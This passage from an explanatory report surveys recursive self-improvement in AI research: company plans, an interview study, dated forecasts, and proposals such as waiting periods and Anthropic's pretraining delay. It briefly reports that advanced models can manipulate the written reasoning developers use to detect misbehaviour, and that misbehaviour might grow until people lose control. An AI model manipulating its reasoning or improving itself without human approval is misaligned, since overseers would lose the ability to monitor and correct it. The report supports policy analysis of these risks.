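In the last scenario, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic is especially unsure what would happen to alignment here. The systems might solve problems that people couldn't, or be wise enough to stop if they failed. But the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might grow worse with each generation until people lost control, and people might not be able to tell which was happening. Daily life could change more slowly than research, since even a superhuman AI can't find out what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades.

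Amodei has given the clearest date for this last scenario. In his January essay, quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation, which would mean between January 2027 and January 2028. In November, he wrote that AI still couldn't do this but might be able to in the near future, and that any company that let it do so would be acting dangerously.

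Other Anthropic staff use the term more loosely. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. That sense includes AI that helps people do research.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Chinese companies

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies attempting recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves the software that trains Gemini, the model it runs on. But people choose what AlphaEvolve works on and how to score the results, so this is AI-assisted research.

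According to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, some researchers at Meta have argued for building "co-improving" AI, which does research together with people, rather than AI that improves itself. Their proposal doesn't establish what Meta itself plans to do.

There is less evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing a closed loop. A professor from China told Field and colleagues in 2025 that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". Other participants who knew Chinese research reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. A few interviews can't show what Chinese companies are doing privately, and the companies' plans may have changed since. Chinese companies are also close enough to follow if an American company succeeds. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of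 Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

### The start-ups

*Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) describes a new group of companies betting that the fastest route to superintelligence is to have AI improve the machinery that produces AI. It reports that four leading figures in computing left Google in August 2026 to automate the scientific method. It also warns that companies now use the language of recursion for marketing, so a product called self-improving may not get better at improving itself.

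Schlak reports that some companies that expect a breakthrough are raising hundreds of millions from investors. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence already has an automated research system that has done very well in contests to train small models and speed up kernels. Those contests don't test whether the system can design a frontier model.

The start-ups have very little money compared with the companies they hope to overtake. By Sacra's figures, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $107 million a day between July and September 2026. At that rate, $500 million would last a start-up less than five days. Most of these start-ups will have to raise far more money or work with a larger partner if research needs large experiments. They have a much better chance if clever agents can make up for a shortage of chips, and a start-up's success would be good evidence that software can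 improve without more compute.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI about what they expected from automated AI research. They had invited 182. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from nonprofits and other parts of the industry.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. In 18 interviews, people worried that automating AI research would make every other risk from AI worse, and in 17 that AI would develop too fast for people to understand or control. Six people mentioned the danger that whoever automated AI research first would gain so much power that nobody could catch up.

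These numbers probably overstate concern among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is silly are less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it. The interviews are better evidence of why informed people disagree than of how many hold each view.

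Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI would have no trouble producing ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

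Company researchers and academics both have reasons to be biased. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched many objections turn out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics are under less pressure to promise a breakthrough, but one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

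Participants also said what would change their minds. Several mentioned time horizons, and one thought it might take another five doublings to reach 40 hours. GPT-5, released shortly before or during the interviews, was a little over four doublings short of 40 hours. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had covered almost three of those doublings. Other milestones included a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity and AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. AI has advanced quickly towards some of these milestones, though none of them would show that it can choose its own research goals.

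### Why more evidence may not settle the argument

The workshop described by Toner and colleagues brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society in July 2025. Participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas about what happens as AI takes over more research.

Some expected an explosion, in which AI might first make research 20% more productive, then ten times and then a hundred times more productive, and the faster progress would soon remove any bottleneck. A "fizzle" starts the same way, but the extra research brings too little improvement to keep the process accelerating. The explosion and the fizzle correspond to high and low returns to research in the standard model.

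Others expected people to remain important. In the Amdahl's law picture, AI never learns to do certain parts of the job, such as inventing whole research programmes, and those parts limit the overall pace. In the "expanding pie" picture, people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so research could become very fast without ever becoming fully automatic.

Early evidence, such as the doubling in the pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic, can fit all four.

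People can also explain away results they didn't expect. At the time of the workshop, AI models were surprisingly bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks could mean progress towards full automation, or only that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check.

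Toner and colleagues rank research tasks by level, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next could indicate how soon it will reach the highest. When their report came out, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that there might be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation.

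Companies could provide other clues. The expanding-pie view would gain support if human researchers kept moving into new kinds of work as AI took over the old ones. A company that stopped hiring junior engineers but kept hiring scientists would presumably expect to automate engineering first. A growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases would suggest that the internal models are especially valuable for research. Toner and colleagues recommend ways for governments to get more of this information, because the public currently relies on what companies choose to publish.

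Participants also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect the rest of the world. An AI that learns new jobs from a few examples could soon be useful almost everywhere. If AI instead needed a lot of data or slow trial and error for each new job, an AI laboratory could automate itself long before much changed outside it. That delay would give governments time to respond, if they knew what was happening inside the laboratory.

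### Dated forecasts

Several companies and commentators have given dates, though for different events. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the AI-forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, predicted a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional by the policy writer Dean Ball, predicted how many AI workers each leading company would soon have. The publication Transformer reported a few weeks later that expectations among company staff varied widely.

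| Forecast or target | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | A self-improvement loop | About 2027 to 2035 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated researcher under human supervision | By March 2028 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI autonomously builds the next generation | Possibly 2027 to January 2028 |
| Hyperdimensional | February 2026 | AI "workforces" of tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands, at each company | Within a year or two |
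| Some company staff, according to Transformer | Spring 2026 | Self-improving AI | As early as the end of 2026 |

The earliest date is less than a month away, and no company has publicly demonstrated a closed loop. OpenAI's date is a target for a less autonomous system than the one Amodei forecasts, so OpenAI could meet it even if his forecast is several years too early. Ball's forecast concerns the number of agents, and current figures are well short of it. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used about three agent-workdays for each human workday, a ratio that would have to grow more than thirtyfold to reach a hundred.

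The people with the best information about these dates mostly work for companies that benefit when others believe in rapid progress, which is a reason for caution. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain the forecasts, since the AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI and has campaigned to slow its development.

### The case for automating research

OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, so that more people can benefit from it. Its other main argument is that automation could improve safety, because an automated AI researcher could work on alignment, and more capable systems could protect important infrastructure and defend people against dangerous AI agents. Pachocki considers the need for such defences the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly.

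Kahn calls this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular, since defences can help if they arrive before the systems they are meant to stop and if people can trust the AI that builds them. But Pachocki himself gives reasons to doubt that people can trust it. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He says advanced models can manipulate this reasoning, and can sometimes finish complicated tasks without writing any.

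Anthropic's experiments with agents offer some support for automated safety research. AI can already help with safety problems that people know how to measure, but that is a weak reason to rely on it for those they don't.

Amodei also argues that democratic countries must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that AI's benefits in medicine and elsewhere are too great to give up. These are reasons for a democratic country to stay ahead, but they don't require letting AI build its successors without supervision.

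### The case against a closed loop

In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says fully autonomous self-improvement is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He thinks Anthropic's data show the company's research moving closer to full autonomy.

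Aguirre is right about the direction, but the data don't show how hard the last steps will be. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the same article that attempts to get AI to train better AI have so far produced minor improvements and no great creative leaps.

Toner and colleagues describe two ways automating AI research could make AI riskier even before AI can improve itself without human help. People would understand less of the research, because AI would produce more of it than they could read. They would also have less time to notice new dangers and respond. Competition would push companies to automate as fast as they could, even if they disliked these effects. In the worst case, an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, and the outside world would learn of it only when the resulting systems started to act.

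Some opponents want governments to forbid certain steps. The Beijing Consensus, a statement cited by Field and colleagues, holds that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". Such a rule would prohibit a closed loop of self-improvement but allow AI to improve itself if a company approved each round.

The 25 researchers were split on red lines like this. Self-improvement is hard to define in a way that covers an intelligence explosion but not ordinary software that makes code run faster. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger. Governments would also have to check that companies obeyed, which one researcher at a leading company called "a nightmare". Another participant described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a simple rule is crude but hard to argue with. Almost all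 participants favoured more transparency, which would help governments choose a limit but wouldn't stop a company from crossing it.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might improve too fast for people to understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for a pause. One signatory wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion" and said these tools must exist before people need them.

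The AI Futures Project went further that month, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes 23 policy ideas, including better ways to verify what AI developers are doing and extending America's lead to give the country more time to manage the risks. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but it could also make their rivals hurry.

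Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips that have many other purposes. A developer that cheated could also take the lead. Countries have agreed on ways to verify arms treaties, but these took decades to develop. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mostly change which company was ahead.

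In September, Amodei (2026) nevertheless called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law to govern the most advanced models. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also set a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

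Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait. The rule would apply whether people or agents direct the research, so nobody would have to define how much automation is too much. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems before the new model influenced its successor.

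### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, but this doesn't automatically stop development. In a LessWrong debate about the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that earlier versions never truly committed Anthropic to pausing, because its leaders could always change the rules. That objection applies to any voluntary policy and is the main argument for putting such limits into law.

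On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

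As an experiment, Anthropic will also adopt a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

Both steps would probably delay dangerous AI only slightly. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods during the delay and use them when training begins.

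The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The other estimates in the table are Lifland's.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
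|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as unaided work, and the new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do the equivalent of 28 days of unaided work, instead of about 34 with the new one. Once they switch to the new model, they need a little over two days to catch up. These delays add up over successive models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes six generations for illustration. Even if each wait stopped all research, six waits would add only 84 days.

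The estimates are uncertain and come from a model built by people who expect AI to improve itself quickly. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, so a weaker rule would achieve less. But they measure only lost time. Six weeks spent protecting a model's weights could prevent a theft, and two weeks of tests could reveal a dangerous flaw, even if neither changed the date of superintelligence.

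But the proposed 60-day waiting period is too short by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies can use for AI research. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.
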